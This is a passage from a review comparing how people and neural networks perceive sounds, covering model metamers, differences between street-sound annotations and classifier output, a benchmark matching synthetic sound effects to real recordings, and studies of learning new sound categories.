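2. Start again with white noise, and calculate how to change the waveform so that the numbers at that layer move closer to those for the speech.
3. Repeat the changes, leaving the network's weights alone, until the numbers almost match.
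4. Check that the network reports the same word for the new sound as for the original.

Later layers depend only on earlier ones, so a sound that matches the original at one layer also gets the same answer from the network. Its waveform can still be very different from the original, because the procedure doesn't preserve details that the layer ignores.

Feather and colleagues made metamers from two networks trained to recognise words, then asked 20 people to identify the word in each metamer from a list of 793. People easily recognised the words in metamers from early layers. Metamers from late layers mostly sounded like noise, and people's accuracy fell sharply, while the networks still recognised the words. A network that correctly identifies a word in ordinary speech can therefore give the same answer for a sound in which people hear no word.

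Other networks generally recognised these metamers poorly too. Across the auditory networks, the metamers that people recognised most often tended to be the ones that other networks recognised. The sounds that a network treats as equivalent therefore depend partly on that network's peculiarities, not only on a general difference between brains and machines.

Adversarial training, which the bird researchers used to make classifiers less sensitive to small changes, made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Altering the output of the simulated inner ear during training helped more than altering the waveform. People still could not recognise many metamers from late layers. The adversarially trained networks that best resisted misleading noise did not clearly have the most recognisable metamers.

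People might have metamers of their own that would sound wrong to someone else. Nobody can check this, because making a metamer requires access to every value inside the system. Feather and colleagues reply that they were able to reduce the problem by changing a network's training or design, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of recognising things. That doesn't show that people are free of it.

The listening task may also have been too hard to reveal everything people heard. Asking people to choose among 793 words is close to asking them to write down what they hear, a kind of test that Lepori and Firestone found insensitive. Asking them to choose between two words, or to say whether a sound contained speech, might show that some of the "noise" still contains a trace of the original.

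Although these experiments used only speech, metamers are relevant to new sounds because they show that a network's later layers can ignore differences that are obvious to people. This could lead an encoder to give a theremin and a siren the same embedding. But the metamers came from a search that started with noise, so they don't show how often two natural sounds would be confused in this way.

Brain scans may be an unreliable way to judge how humanlike a network is. Alavilli and McDermott found that the networks that performed most like people also tended to be better at predicting activity in the auditory cortex. But across 17 auditory networks, Feather and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how well a network predicted that activity and how well people could recognise its metamers.

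### What people notice in a street

People and networks can differ in which sounds they report even when both could recognise them. For *Exploring Differences between Human Perception and Model Inference in Audio Event Recognition*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2024) recorded three hours of sound with a chest-worn GoPro camera during walks through Shanghai, London, Ghent and Rotterdam. Ten professional annotators marked the "prominent and noticeable" sounds and described them in their own words. With help from GPT-4, the researchers matched these descriptions to 86 AudioSet labels. They then ran six AudioSet-trained networks on the same recordings.

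The networks marked sounds more readily than people did. Their combined output agreed best with the annotations when the researchers counted a moment as containing a sound if even one annotator had marked it. When the researchers required marks from more annotators, more of the networks' detections counted as false. But the networks missed 15% to 20% of the periods in which people had marked something.

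The annotators disagreed with each other most about faint or brief sounds such as coughs and tearing, while the networks disagreed most about noise from vehicles, including buses, trucks and trains. City dwellers are used to ignoring traffic, whereas the networks were trained on a library in which every labelled sound counts equally.

The annotators and the networks did different tasks. The annotators could see the video and were asked to note what stood out, while the networks had been trained to report everything present. An annotator who left out a passing bus had probably heard it. The study therefore doesn't show that either people or networks are better at detecting sounds, but it is useful for someone who wants a classifier to report what a person would find worth mentioning.

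### A task on which networks beat people

Ash gave people part of the Doppelganger benchmark, which pairs each synthetic sound effect with its real source recording. In one task, listeners heard a synthetic clip and six real ones, and picked its source. All six recordings were of the same kind of event, such as a door, so identifying the event didn't help. In another task, listeners heard a real clip and its synthetic version, and picked the real one. The results cover 49 people.

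| Task | Guessing | People | CLAP, no further training | CLAP with extra trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source among six | 16.7% | 82.3% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Pick the real clip of two | 50.0% | 71.3% | not reported | 100% |

CLAP made fewer than half as many errors as people in finding the source, although it was not trained to match synthetic sounds with real ones. The scores with extra layers are harder to compare with people's scores, because those layers were trained on other sounds from the same generator and the listeners had no such practice. The layers that reliably picked out the real clip did much worse with a generator they had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.747.

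Even without extra training, CLAP was not tested under quite the same conditions as people. People heard the middle 3.5 seconds of each clip, while CLAP received five seconds. Ash had also used CLAP to filter the clips, but that probably doesn't explain the result. In the larger test with 3,065 candidates, also run without extra training, the five encoders not used for filtering all found the source more often than CLAP.

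Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for people's errors either, even though everyone who finished received the same pay. Almost every clip was judged by several people, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 82.3% to 83.9%. Voting should have removed most random mistakes, so the listeners evidently found the same clips difficult.

In a test on whale calls, however, Kim and colleagues asked which of three sounds, if any, was identical to a reference, and people were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The matching clip is an exact copy, so a simple program could find it by comparing the recordings number by number. The poor score reflects how an audio-language model handles several sounds in one recording, not a general weakness of computers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on the full set of these questions.

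Both tasks involve matching particular recordings, as the experiments with repeated noise did, so a listener can do them without working out what different foxes have in common.

### Learning a new sound from the same few examples

To find out whether people learn new sounds from fewer examples than networks do, a researcher would have to give both the same few recordings of an unfamiliar sound and test them on new recordings of it. No such study appears to have been published for sounds other than speech.

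The whale benchmark comes close to a test on unfamiliar sounds, because few of its listeners are likely to have known the animals. Ten people, half of them with expertise in audio, each answered 54 questions. People and most of the models scored close to chance when naming the species. Kim and colleagues gave neither the people nor the models any labelled examples, so the test measured what they already knew about whales but not how fast they would learn.

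In *Auditory category learning emerges from multiple neurocomputational systems*, Dong, Hong and Feng (2026) recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of people learning two new categories of artificial "ripple" sounds. They compared the recordings with changes inside several networks during training. The similarities were statistically reliable but tiny, with correlations of about 0.02. They did not compare how many examples the people and networks needed or how accurate each became.

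The evidence that people learn new sounds faster than networks is indirect. In the most relevant experiment, people made far fewer errors with Japanese words than a program did, but they already knew most of the speech sounds, and the program was a small one from 2014. Other experiments show that people can learn artificial sound categories, but they did not test networks. Alavilli and McDermott found that filtering impaired people's recognition less than networks', but they used sounds that both already knew.

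Researchers have run the missing experiment with pictures instead of sounds. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught three families of invented three-dimensional objects to people and to six image networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The people and networks went through the same 36 pictures six times, with feedback on each answer. After each round, they classified 51 new pictures.

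The networks learned from about as few pictures as people did, but they improved on the training pictures first and on new ones only later, whereas people improved on both together. The human average leaves out five of the 12 participants, who showed no sign of learning, so it describes only successful learners. Huber and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and DiCarlo in which networks given one or a few pictures of new objects generalised less well than people did.

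Hearing may not follow the same pattern, since sounds, unlike pictures, change over time and mix with each other. But researchers could use the same design with artificial sounds and plot d′ on new sounds against the number of examples each person and network had received.
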